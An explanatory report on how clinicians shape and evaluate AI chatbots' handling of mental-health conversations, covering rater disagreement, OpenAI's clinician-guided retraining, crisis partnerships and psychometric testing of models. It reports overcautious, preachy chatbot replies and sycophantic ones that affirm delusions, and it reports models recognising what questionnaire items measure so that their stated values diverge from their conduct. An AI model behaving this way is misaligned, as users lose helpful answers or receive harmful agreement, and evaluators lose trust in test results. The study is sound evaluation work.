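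Badawi and colleagues conclude that automated judges cannot yet assess safety reliably. They may be right, but these figures are not strong evidence for that conclusion. The experts gave seven of the nine models average safety scores between 4.72 and 4.96, and even a competent judge can easily rank nearly tied models in a different order. The good results also call for caution, because they are averages over 1,000 conversations, which can hide a judge's failure to detect a rare bad reply.

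All the judges in these four studies are models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well be better, but someone would have to repeat the comparison with clinicians to find out.

### Error or a difference of opinion?

Researchers can reduce clinicians' mistakes by training them better or consulting more clinicians. Neither will remove a disagreement between people who understand the answer but want different things from it.

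Jafari and colleagues gave three psychiatrists a 90-minute training session and asked them to rate 360 replies from four language models on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies, was 0.27 overall, and the rest of the variation came from the raters. The psychiatrists differed most over replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts and least over replies about ADHD, though the gap was modest.

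In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists said they had looked for different things. One first checked whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most replies that couldn't. Another, who said "There's no blood test for a good response," worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. The third, who gave the lowest marks overall, stressed that a reply that works in one culture may be completely wrong in another.

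The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether the model had been clear about its limits. The strictest gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, because so few reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient thought a reply was clear enough if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The strictest psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the most lenient had given a 4.

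Neither expert had misread anything. They would probably have agreed on which replies contained a reminder, and disagreed only on whether it was necessary. A team could therefore split the scale into two parts. An automated judge could answer the factual question of whether the reminder is there, but someone has to decide how many points it is worth and defend that decision.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that better training could not resolve such disagreements. That is plausible for disagreements about values, but too pessimistic about the ratings as a whole. The VERA-MH clinicians agreed much more when the questions were narrower. On empathy, the professionals in CounselBench had an alpha of 0.83, while the three psychiatrists had one slightly below zero. Part of that difference may come from the replies. CounselBench's raters compared four answers of very uneven quality, while the psychiatrists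 read replies from newer models that may have been much alike, and statistics like alpha fall when replies vary little in quality. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted their own ratings.

Asking clinicians to grade some answers again a few weeks later would measure how consistent each clinician's grades are. Asking for their reasons also helps, because a clinician who overlooked a sentence will usually change the grade on seeing it, whereas one who holds a different view will not.

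Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts. Under the criteria that Reese and colleagues used, a reply is at fault if it challenges a delusion, gives any advice beyond seeking professional help, or encourages the user to keep talking. OpenAI published an example of an improved reply to a user who believed that aircraft were stealing their thoughts. The reply tells the user that no aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises, and asks which part feels most frightening. It would fail on all three counts, although clinicians had advised both teams. Research on patients or users could show whether contradicting a delusion makes it stronger, but it can't settle how much risk to accept so that adults can talk about whatever they like, because that is a question of values.

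Cultural differences are harder to study with the raters researchers have recruited so far. CounselBench's professionals all practised in the United States, and the three psychiatrists had all trained there. Agreement among them is weak evidence of what a clinician in Lagos or Seoul would say.

### What to do with a split verdict

Suppose the man who hears signals in his radiator gets a reply asking what the signals are like. Five clinicians grade the reply. Three accept it, and two reject it because it might strengthen his belief. The team still has to enter something in its dataset.

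If three of five experts judge a reply acceptable, the team could record the majority verdict. A vote is quick and removes isolated slips, but the recorded verdict looks the same as a unanimous one. If the two dissenters are the only ones who regularly treat psychosis, the team has also discarded its best-informed opinions. Averaging scores can also produce a mark that nobody thought right, as when a lenient psychiatrist's 4 and a strict one's 2 average to 3.

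Discussion until everyone agrees catches mistakes better, because a clinician who missed something can learn of it from the others. But it takes more time, and the most senior or stubborn person may wear the others down. Jafari and colleagues warn that a long discussion may measure conformity instead of independent judgement. A team can guard against this by keeping the verdicts from before the discussion along with the final one.

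The team could also record the disagreement. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group led from Stanford University did this for part of MENTAT, a dataset of 203 questions about everyday psychiatric work, each with five possible answers. The questions on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring have one correct answer, and the clinicians who wrote them settled conflicts by debate. For the 57 questions on triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) and documentation, eight clinicians instead rated every answer from 0 to 100, and could rate several highly. The group then used a statistical model to turn the ratings into a probability that experts would prefer each answer, allowing for some raters being stricter than others.

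The Stanford AI Lab reports that language models did well on diagnosis and treatment but much worse on triage and documentation. Part of the drop may come from questions that split experts, since even an expert will often fail to pick the group's favourite answer to these. A similar problem arises in checking an automated judge, because a judge that gives a defensible but less popular rating has not necessarily made an error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes how the results can mislead when more than one rating is correct, and finds that the way researchers ask people for their ratings matters.

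If a dataset records the split between clinicians, it no longer gives a single right answer, but a chatbot still has to send the man one reply. A three-to-two split also doesn't show why the clinicians disagreed. Jafari and colleagues suggest that clinicians state their general approach before they start, so that the dataset shows who holds which view. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians who share its approach. This is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because its next user may be in crisis or just curious. Jafari and colleagues also suggest treating strong disagreement as a warning that the system should be more cautious or send the case to a person.

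Finally, the team could drop the disputed reply and test models only where clinicians agree. A company would then find it hard to dismiss a failure as a matter of taste. Transluce took a milder form of this approach when it separated seven behaviours with well-understood effects from seven exploratory ones, but kept both. Dropping disputed cases makes a test easier and probably makes the automated judge look more accurate. The VERA-MH clinicians were unanimous on 336 of 450 ratings, so this rule would have discarded about a quarter of their work. If other clinicians disagree on the same topics as the three psychiatrists did, a disproportionate share of the discarded cases would be about suicide and psychosis. Lamparth and colleagues kept their low-agreement questions because they wanted to capture the ambiguous cases. A team that does leave such cases out of its score could at least publish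 them alongside it, with the models' replies and the clinicians' reasons, so that users and other clinicians can see what the score does not cover.

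## How has clinical advice changed what models are trained to do?

Even when clinicians disagree about one answer in four, a company can train a model on the answers they agree about. The best-documented example is a retrained version of GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released on 3 October 2025 and explained on 27 October. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from the Global Physician Network had contributed over the preceding months. The network by then had nearly 300 members, who had practised in 60 countries. In an earlier account of its safeguards, OpenAI had mentioned working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries.

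### From a definition to a reply

Take a user who tells ChatGPT that they like talking to it more than to real people. OpenAI describes five steps for working out what the model should reply and teaching it to do so:

1. **Define the problem.** The company maps the kinds of harm a conversation could do and starts a taxonomy. The one for emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes it from healthy use.
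2. **Begin to measure it.** Tests, data from real conversations and research with users show where things go wrong.
3. **Validate the approach.** Outside experts in mental health and safety review the definitions and policies.
4. **Mitigate the risks.** Engineers train the model further and change the product around it, for example by adding reminders to take a break.
5. **Keep measuring and repeat.** The company checks whether the changes worked and revises them if they did not.

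In OpenAI's example of the result, ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is meant to add to what other people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A therapist might well ask the same question and use the answer to help the patient talk to other people, but when a chatbot asks it, the user responds by telling the chatbot more.

Clinicians wrote ideal answers for the model to imitate, and engineers used their safety ratings to judge whether a new version was better. Clinicians also wrote detailed analyses, which could show why an answer was bad as well as how bad it was. Some gave general advice. Each of the 170 clinicians did at least one of these four things, but OpenAI did not say how many did each, so we don't know whether only a few or most of them wrote training examples.

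The update also changed the Model Spec. Besides the passages on real-world relationships and ungrounded beliefs, OpenAI made it more explicit that a model should respond safely and with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania, and that it should pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. The new section on real-world ties has "root" authority, and neither users nor developers can override a rule at that level, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. A user can tell ChatGPT to be blunter, but should not be able to make it encourage them to drop their friends.

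A written rule changes a model's behavior only once the model is trained to follow it, and OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models can do. A model can also learn to give the right answers for unintended reasons, then fail in situations unlike its training examples. For instance, it might learn not to affirm beliefs about hostile aircraft but still congratulate a sleepless user who claims to have overturned modern physics.

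OpenAI added emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests for future models. This change may last longer than any single retraining. Engineers who have never met a clinician now have to look at the scores on these tests before a release, though a poor score does not automatically prevent one.

### What the results mean

OpenAI published three kinds of evidence about the October model:

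| Type of conversation | Clinicians' grading, compared with GPT-4o | Automated grading, August version of GPT-5 to October version | Estimate from real use, compared with August version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 39% fewer undesired answers (677 graded) | 27% to 92% acceptable | 65% fewer answers short of the standard |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer (630 graded) | 77% to 91% acceptable | 65% fewer |
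| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer (507 graded) | 50% to 97% acceptable | About 80% fewer |

All nine results show improvement, but the columns are hard to compare. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with a newer model, the August version of GPT-5. heise online's *ChatGPT*, a German news report, found it unclear why OpenAI had used a different model for comparison. The test conversations also differed. The clinicians' results are relative reductions, so a 39% drop could mean a fall from 50% undesired answers to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%.

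Converting the automated scores into reductions removes one of these differences. Unacceptable answers fell by 89% for psychosis and mania (from 73% to 8%), 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. So self-harm improved least in the automated scores but most in the clinicians' grades. The August model may have been worse than GPT-4o at handling delusions, which would make the automated gain look bigger, or the automated judge may have graded more leniently than the clinicians. Clinicians would have to grade the August model's answers to find out.

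OpenAI's choice of test cases also inflates the gains on the automated tests. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the update, the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Two models that each fail one conversation in ten, independently of each other, are equally good overall. But on a test made up only of conversations the first model failed, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the August model still passed 27% of the psychosis and mania test, but it partly explains that low starting score.

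Two older self-harm tests are probably a better guide, because they already existed when the August model launched. The share of acceptable answers rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on one and from 80.5% to 89.0% on the other. Failures therefore fell by 47% and 44%, which is substantial but much less than an 89% reduction.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from clinical advice. On the same tests, failures involving exploitative sexual content fell by 58%, and OpenAI did not mention clinicians helping with those. Some of the progress on self-harm might have happened anyway as the company retrained the model. To isolate the clinicians' contribution, OpenAI would have to train two versions that differed only in whether they used the clinicians' work, and it has not published such a comparison.

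The estimates from real use cover only conversations that OpenAI's software recognised as sensitive. The reductions of 65% to 80% are relative to the rate before the update, so they do not show what share of answers still fell short of OpenAI's standard. If 5% fell short before, an 80% reduction leaves 1%. heise online was therefore wrong to infer from the reductions that more than 20% still fell short.

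OpenAI set the standard and did most of the grading. It wrote the taxonomies, picked the cases and ran the automated judge, so a score of 92% means that 92% of answers were acceptable under OpenAI's own policy. The clinicians' grading is more independent evidence, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. But OpenAI recruited them, and some may have graded a model that had learned from ideal answers they wrote themselves. A later independent test by Transluce supports the general finding of improvement, since newer models did much better in obvious crises, though they were still weak in less clear-cut cases.

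### Does it matter that outside experts come third?

Outside experts first appear in OpenAI's account at step three, after the company has defined the problem and begun to measure it. At that point a reviewer can easily object that a definition of mania is too narrow, but it is harder to object that the company is working on the wrong problems.

OpenAI says that clinicians validated its choice of problems. It began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and it regarded the most acute form of depression as covered by its work on suicide. These priorities are defensible, but they leave out people whose conversations never look like an emergency, such as a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder who keeps asking whether they ran someone over. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) gives the example of someone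 who asks for help planning a diet of 500 calories a day. An agreeable model may simply provide the plan. Eating disorders might have been among OpenAI's first priorities if it had started by asking clinicians which conversations worried them most.

The published order of the steps may also understate the clinicians' influence. The fifth step leads back to the first, so an objection raised in one round can change the definitions in the next. By July 2025, OpenAI had a psychiatrist on staff who could have contributed from the start. The company could settle the question by publishing its definitions from before and after the outside review.

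Clinicians are even further from the final wording of the Model Spec. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. The company lists research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and global affairs among the functions that weigh in, but not clinicians. It describes much of the writing as translating existing work into a simpler and more consistent form. This makes the document readable, but clinical advice often depends on details that a simpler rule omits. For example, it may be right not to reassure a particular patient again tonight, but a model should not follow that rule with everyone.

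### Carrying a warning into the next conversation

In the next major update, in May 2026, clinicians helped decide how a new mechanism should work. It addressed a problem described by the head of Mpathic, a company that works on the safety of AI conversations, who told Axios that people seldom say they are at risk but show it over time in small ways that a clinician would notice.

The woman in the earlier example might mention on Monday that she has given away her dog, then ask for the story about a last letter in a new conversation on Tuesday. The model may have no reason to connect the two.

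OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two changes. The company trained ChatGPT to reinterpret a request in light of earlier messages in the same conversation. It also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry a warning from one conversation to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT can then try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer. OpenAI distinguishes the notes from the general memory it uses to personalise replies.

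Psychiatrists and psychologists from the Global Physician Network, including specialists in suicide prevention and forensic psychology, advised on when the system should write a note, how much earlier context it should consider, and for how long. These are clinical questions with risks on either side. If a note expires after a day, the system may miss someone who is planning harm over a week. If it lasts for months, someone who was desperate in March may get a wary answer in June when they ask how to tie up a boat. OpenAI did not publish the time limit or the threshold for writing a note, so other clinicians cannot judge whether the advice was good.

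In tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

The announcement does not make clear whether these increases are relative or in percentage points, but either way, an increase of 50% means that ChatGPT must have failed at least a third of these tests before the update. Since the new rate of safe responses cannot exceed 100%, the old rate was at most 67% if the increase was relative and at most 50% if it was in percentage points. The tests were deliberately difficult, and ordinary conversations would have gone better. Still, the update came seven months after the retraining that OpenAI had announced with scores above 90%, which shows how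 much a score depends on the kind of risk that testers think to include.

OpenAI also evaluated the notes themselves more than 4,000 times. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that about two thirds of the notes scored 4 and the rest 5. On a scale starting at 1, it could also mean that most were perfect and one in six got the lowest mark:

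(5 − 4.34) / (5 − 1) ≈ 0.165

A small error in a note may do no harm, but a note that attributes a fictional character's suicidal thoughts to the novelist could distort later conversations. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether users can read or correct their notes.

### Anthropic and crisis organisations

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has relied more visibly on crisis organisations than on a large network of clinicians. Its main partner is ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of vetted helplines and services in more than 170 countries. Anthropic uses a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations on its website for signs that a user may need support. When it finds them, a banner offers the user a chat with a trained professional, a helpline or other local services.

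The classifier also checks for fiction centred on suicide, so the banner can offer help to a user who may be writing about themselves, without making Claude refuse to write the story. This doesn't solve the problem Transluce identified, because Claude might still write a farewell letter that someone intends to use.

ThroughLine has influenced the model as well as the banner, because Anthropic passes what it learns from the organisation to its training team, partly so that Claude does not simply refuse to discuss self-harm. Anthropic trains Claude using human feedback and material it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character, and in-house experts advise on sensitive conversations. The company has also begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is gathering guidance from clinicians, researchers and people who have lived with suicidal thoughts.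 Claude's help pages now offer a free safety plan and answers to common worries about calling a helpline, written with ThroughLine.

In Anthropic's published tests, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, responded appropriately more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, with most of the improvement in long conversations. For single messages with a clear risk, the rate of appropriate responses rose from 97.2% to 98.6%. In longer simulated conversations, it rose from 56% to 86%. In the hardest test, Anthropic had the models continue real conversations in which users had described mental health struggles, including some conversations that older models had handled badly. The rate in that test rose from 36% to 91%.

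These results can't show what the partnerships achieved, because Opus 4.5 differed from Opus 4.1 in many other ways. Anthropic attributes part of the gain in longer conversations to the newer models being better at acknowledging a user's beliefs without reinforcing them. Readers also can't use the figures to rank Claude against ChatGPT, because each company wrote its own test and its own definition of an appropriate answer. According to Partnership on AI (2026), companies agree that suicide and self-harm are a key challenge but have no common approach to them.

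### Google's changes to Gemini

Tech Brew's *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support* (2026) reports that Google announced changes to its Gemini chatbot in April 2026, a month after the family of a man who had died by suicide sued the company. Google's clinical director for consumer and mental health co-signed the announcement, *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026). It describes a redesigned "Help is available" panel, which clinical experts helped to develop. If Gemini recognises a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, the user can now call, text or chat with a helpline, or visit its website, with one touch. The option stays on the screen for the rest of the conversation, so a user who first decides against calling can reconsider later.

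Google also trained Gemini not to agree with false beliefs and to distinguish gently between what a user experiences and what is objectively true. With the man and his radiator, Gemini might accept that he hears something and is frightened, but not that his neighbours are sending it. For minors, Google has rules against Gemini claiming to be human, simulating intimacy or expressing needs of its own. The announcement includes no test results for these changes, so outsiders have less evidence to judge them by than they do for OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

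All three companies depend on services they don't control. ThroughLine supplies helplines to Anthropic and has also worked with Google on the crisis links in its search engine, while OpenAI sends users in many countries to ThroughLine's public directory. Sharing a directory means each company does not have to check thousands of numbers itself, but one incorrect number could mislead users of several products. Helplines also need enough people to answer. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate contacted a helpline, helplines would receive 120,000 contacts a week from them. Google has promised helplines around the world $30 million over three years to expand their capacity.

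### Can safer answers become cold or intrusive?

A model trained to be careful with people in danger may also be careful with people who are not in danger. On 14 October 2025, before OpenAI had published its account of the clinicians' work, Sam Altman wrote that the company's caution about mental health had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports that he planned to relax the restrictions in most cases, because OpenAI now had better tools and had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

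Some clinicians object to how chatbots respond to people in danger. John Torous, who directs the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told Crisis Now that a chatbot usually responds to someone who is suicidal by telling them, in effect, to talk to someone else. A referral may be right but still feel like a rejection, especially if the chatbot says nothing else.

OpenAI later conceded part of the objection in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which introduced a new default model in March. The company said the previous model could be "overly cautious or preachy" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, the old model began by assuring them that they were not broken, while the new one went more directly to the dating scene. OpenAI also cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

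Complaints like these come from users, who don't always approve of what helps them. In this example, though, a clinician would probably have agreed with them, because the question contained no sign that the person felt broken. A therapist who opened with that remark would also be guessing.

The change of tone coincided with slightly worse safety scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that acceptable answers on the main self-harm test, which is deliberately hard, fell from 92.3% to 89.5%, so failures rose by about a third. In newer tests, where a simulated user keeps the conversation going, scores fell from 92.0% to 91.1% for self-harm and from 100% to 98.5% for psychosis and mania. The score for emotional reliance improved from 95.2% to 99.2%. On HealthBench, the new model asked for missing information more often but was worse at handling emergencies, particularly at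 judging when to ask for more context before referring someone.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It had found no increase in undesirable self-harm answers when it tried the model with real users, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The models differed in other ways, so the drop may have had nothing to do with tone. But it would also make sense if some of the old model's irritating caution had been protecting people. OpenAI accepted that risk for a more pleasant product.

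Anthropic describes the same tension more directly. It gave newer models a broad set of old conversations in which an earlier Claude may have been sycophantic, and checked whether the newer models changed course. Haiku 4.5 did so appropriately 37% of the time, and Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. Some of these conversations may have needed no correction, so the low percentages may overstate the problem. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but found that this could feel excessive to users. It reduced the tendency in Opus, and thinks this probably explains Opus's lower score.

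Outright refusal seems to be a small part of the problem. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research. Refusals are easy to count, but counting them doesn't detect condescending answers. Rubrics such as those in MentalHealthBench could measure condescension if clinicians and users wrote criteria for it.

A system can also intrude by remembering too much or telling someone else. OpenAI tested whether safety summaries made ordinary conversations worse and found no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. People may still object to the company keeping notes on their state of mind, even if they notice no difference in the replies.

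The trusted contact feature goes further, because it can alert another person. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), the Japanese version of the 7 May launch announcement, an adult can choose one friend, relative or carer. ChatGPT may notify that person if automated systems and trained reviewers conclude that the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern. The feature is optional, which largely answers the objection that it is intrusive, but it protects only people who find it and set it up, preferably before they need it. Chatterjee examined the feature four months after the launch in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (2026), and the setup looked likely to be difficult for someone already in crisis.

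## Can psychological tests made for people be used on models?

Some psychologists and psychiatrists have examined models using questionnaires and interviews that their professions developed for people. A short questionnaire that revealed whether a model defers too much to authority might spare a developer from running thousands of test conversations. The results from 2025 and 2026 are mostly discouraging. Models often answer questionnaires fairly consistently, but their answers poorly predict what they write for ordinary tasks.

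Psychologists bring questionnaires, experience with experiments that change one thing at a time, and rules for judging a measurement. Suppose an employer gives job applicants a questionnaire on conscientiousness. To establish its construct validity, a psychologist would check whether people get roughly the same score a month later, whether the score agrees with other measures, such as former colleagues' ratings, and whether high scorers miss fewer deadlines. A questionnaire that passes these checks with people may still fail them with a language model, so researchers have to repeat the checks on the model.

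### Four chatbots and 53,472 people

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes values as lasting goals that compete with one another. Power over other people, for example, competes with universalism, his term for concern for all people and for nature. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) applied this theory to the August 2023 versions of four chatbots: Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

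Schwartz's questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of people, three for each of 19 values. One describes someone who thinks people should always follow rules. People taking the questionnaire rate how much each person described resembles them, from 1 to 6. The researchers instead asked each model how well the description matched the personality its creators wanted it to have. Each model completed the questionnaire ten times, and the researchers compared the results with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

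Some respondents give everything a high rating, so the scoring measures relative importance:

score for a value = average rating of its three descriptions − average rating of all 57

A model that gave 6 to all three descriptions of tolerance and averaged 4.5 overall would score 1.5 for tolerance.

All four models put more weight on universalism than the median human group did, and less on achievement, power and saving face. Three of them also put more weight on self-direction (independent thought and action). The researchers worried that, in therapy, a model with these priorities might accept whatever a patient wants when a therapist would press for change, or encourage a patient from a traditional family to put independence first.

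To see whether the scores predicted decisions, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave the models two mental health dilemmas, one between universalism and power and the other between self-direction and tradition. The models chose universalism and self-direction in all 80 answers. The researchers took this as support for the questionnaire, but when every model gives the same answer, nobody can tell whether a higher score goes with different behaviour. GPT-3.5, the only model that had not scored clearly above people on self-direction, also chose self-direction every time.

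There are other reasons for caution. A model trained on its maker's public statements could describe the personality its maker wanted without having it. Also, 40 questionnaires from four models are closer to four respondents than to 40. Schwartz's theory groups achievement with power and self-direction with stimulation, but the models' scores for achievement and power were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.07), and models that scored high on self-direction tended to score low on stimulation, or the reverse (−0.47). Hadar-Shoval and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small, and wrote of "value-like" constructs because they did not think the models had human values.

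### Do the answers stay the same?

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, changing one detail at a time. When the researchers reworded the items but kept the meaning, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 people who answered both versions. For most models, ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon changed no more than a quarter of the answers.

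Reversing the order of the options changed the answers much more. People's answers hardly depend on whether a scale starts with "strongly disagree" or "strongly agree". But Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, about as many as if it had picked at random from five or six options.

Researchers often average a model's scores from the original and reversed orders of the answer options, which can hide the effect of order. If a model always picks the first option on a five-point scale, it scores 1 in one order and 5 in the other, and the average of 3 looks like a moderate opinion.

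A model may also have read the questionnaire during training, along with articles explaining what each item measures. Since most models coped with new wordings, memorisation probably does not fully explain their answers. But a model can also work out what an unfamiliar item measures. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, asked models which value or personality trait various items measured. On established questionnaires, the models' average F1 scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.83. When the items were realistic requests with possible replies, which human raters had linked to the same values and traits, the average was 0.09.

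The researchers then rewrote 84 questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have nothing left to say. In the original personality questionnaire, the trait an item measured explained 49% of the variation in a model's ratings. After the rewriting it explained 24%, when chance alone would give about 9%. The drop for the values questionnaire was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and could have been due to chance. Some of a model's apparent personality therefore seems to come from recognising which items belong together, although the rewritten items may also be worse measures of the traits.

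Some clinical questionnaires have built-in checks for careless or implausibly virtuous answers. *MindShift* (2025), which is more optimistic about testing models, counts these checks as an advantage of the MMPI, a long questionnaire that clinicians use to assess personality and mental disorders. But the checks rely on what is implausible for a person. Someone who denies ever having been angry is probably not being honest, whereas a model that denies it may be telling the truth.

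### Do different measures agree?

Models' scores on one questionnaire often correlate with their scores on another. Jung and colleagues found that models scoring higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. Song and colleagues found average correlations of 0.74 between two questionnaires on values and 0.77 between two on personality. These correlations are weaker evidence that the questionnaires are valid than they would be for people. If a model recognises what both questionnaires measure and gives the socially approved answer each time, its scores will agree whether or not it has any stable values.

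Another approach is to change one value and see which others change with it. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, did this with two small models by giving them characters to play and altering their internal activity. They used the models' answers to map which values influenced which. In tests on new characters and questions, the values this map predicted would change did so 57% to 74% of the time, compared with 43% to 51% for a map based on Schwartz's theory.

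So the theory may not describe these models well. However, the researchers had GPT-4o draw the map based on Schwartz's theory, and some of that map's errors may come from GPT-4o rather than the theory. Their own map was not very precise either, because about half of the values it predicted would stay the same changed anyway.

### Do stated values predict conduct?

Jung and colleagues compared the models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in everyday tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, and recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were moving to large US cities. Scores on these questionnaires are related to behaviour in people, but in models the relationship was weak or reversed, so that some of the models with the best scores showed the most bias. Larger models tended to score better than smaller ones from the same family on the racism questionnaire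 but to do worse on the neighbourhood task.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on a test of sexism, but the letters it wrote for women used many words about warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can hurt their chances of being hired. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not.

Counting words in letters is a debatable measure of sexism, and the researchers used only one task per questionnaire. But Song and colleagues found a similar gap by a different method. They took 104 real requests, each with five possible replies, and calculated how likely each of eight models was to write each reply. They then ranked the values expressed in each model's likely replies. The correlation between this ranking and the one from the values questionnaires averaged only about 0.3, and for personality the average was between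 0.11 and 0.26.

People's questionnaire scores, by contrast, helped predict which of the same replies they would identify with, so the replies were related to what the questionnaires measure, at least for people. The study covers only models whose internal probabilities researchers can access, and a model might write something quite different from all five replies.

When the researchers told models to answer as, for instance, an elderly or a conservative person, the questionnaire scores shifted much as European survey data would predict. The models' likely replies also changed, but the changes did not resemble the human pattern. If the same is true of clinical roles, a simulated patient could complete a depression questionnaire convincingly and still not talk like a depressed person.

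Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) took the title of *Mind the Value-Action Gap* from research on people who, for example, care about the environment but do not recycle. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work and religion, to make 132 situations, and tested seven models on 56 values in each. They first asked each model how far it agreed with a value. In a separate task, they had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. This gave 7,392 comparisons per model (132 × 56).

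The two answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of comparisons, depending on the model. The paper's main measure looks much worse, with F1 scores from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. The reason is that models agree with most values, and this F1 score ignores cases where a model endorses the value both times. Suppose that out of 100 values a model endorses 75 both times, rejects 10 both times and is inconsistent on 15:

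F1 = (2 × 10) / (2 × 10 + 15) ≈ 0.57

A model that rejects only 2 values both times and is inconsistent on 19 gets an F1 score of 4/23, or 0.17, although it is consistent 81% of the time instead of 85%. Quoting only the F1 score makes the models sound far less consistent than they were, but quoting only the percentage hides how badly they did on the values they claimed to reject.

In 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts, GPT-3.5 said it disagreed with a value and then chose the action that expressed that value. A general habit of picking the affirmative action could explain this just as well as a gap between values and conduct. The labels are also questionable. In one example that Shen and colleagues consider risky, a model said it disagreed with "social power" at work in India but then chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, which many people would call management.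 The study also compares two kinds of multiple-choice answer, because the model picked each "action" from a pair of sentences.

### A psychiatrist interviews Claude

Most of these studies used small or older models. The evidence on a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, comes from the system card (a safety report) that Anthropic published in April 2026. The psychiatrist Fukui (2026), in *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?*, believes this was the first system card from a major developer to include a clinical psychiatric assessment of the model itself. Fukui notes that Anthropic presented the assessment as a contribution to the model's welfare, not as a safety test.

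According to Anthropic, an external psychiatrist spent about 20 hours with an early version of the model. The psychiatrist took a psychodynamic approach, encouraging the model to voice whatever came up and looking for hidden conflicts. They held three or four half-hour sessions a week, grouped into blocks totaling four to six hours. The model could see earlier sessions in the same block but started each new block with no memory of the last.

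The psychiatrist described the model as having a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with good impulse control, a firm grip on reality and no signs of psychosis. The main concerns in the sessions were loneliness, uncertainty about identity and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. The psychiatrist expected the model to function at a high level in ordinary use while suppressing distress about failure.

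It is hard to know how much weight to give the assessment, because it was one psychiatrist's reading and psychiatrists disagree even about single replies. Clinically recognisable patterns in a conversation also do not show what produced them. Psychiatrists could not reliably tell PARRY from a patient, although the program represented its emotions as three numbers. Anthropic calls the assessment exploratory and does not treat the patterns as evidence that the underlying processes are human.

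The psychiatrist also wrote a test that others could repeat more easily. It had 75 control prompts and 400 emotionally charged prompts designed to provoke eight psychological defences, such as denial. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the automated judge, found a defence in 2% of Mythos Preview's responses, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4 and 4% for Opus 4.6.

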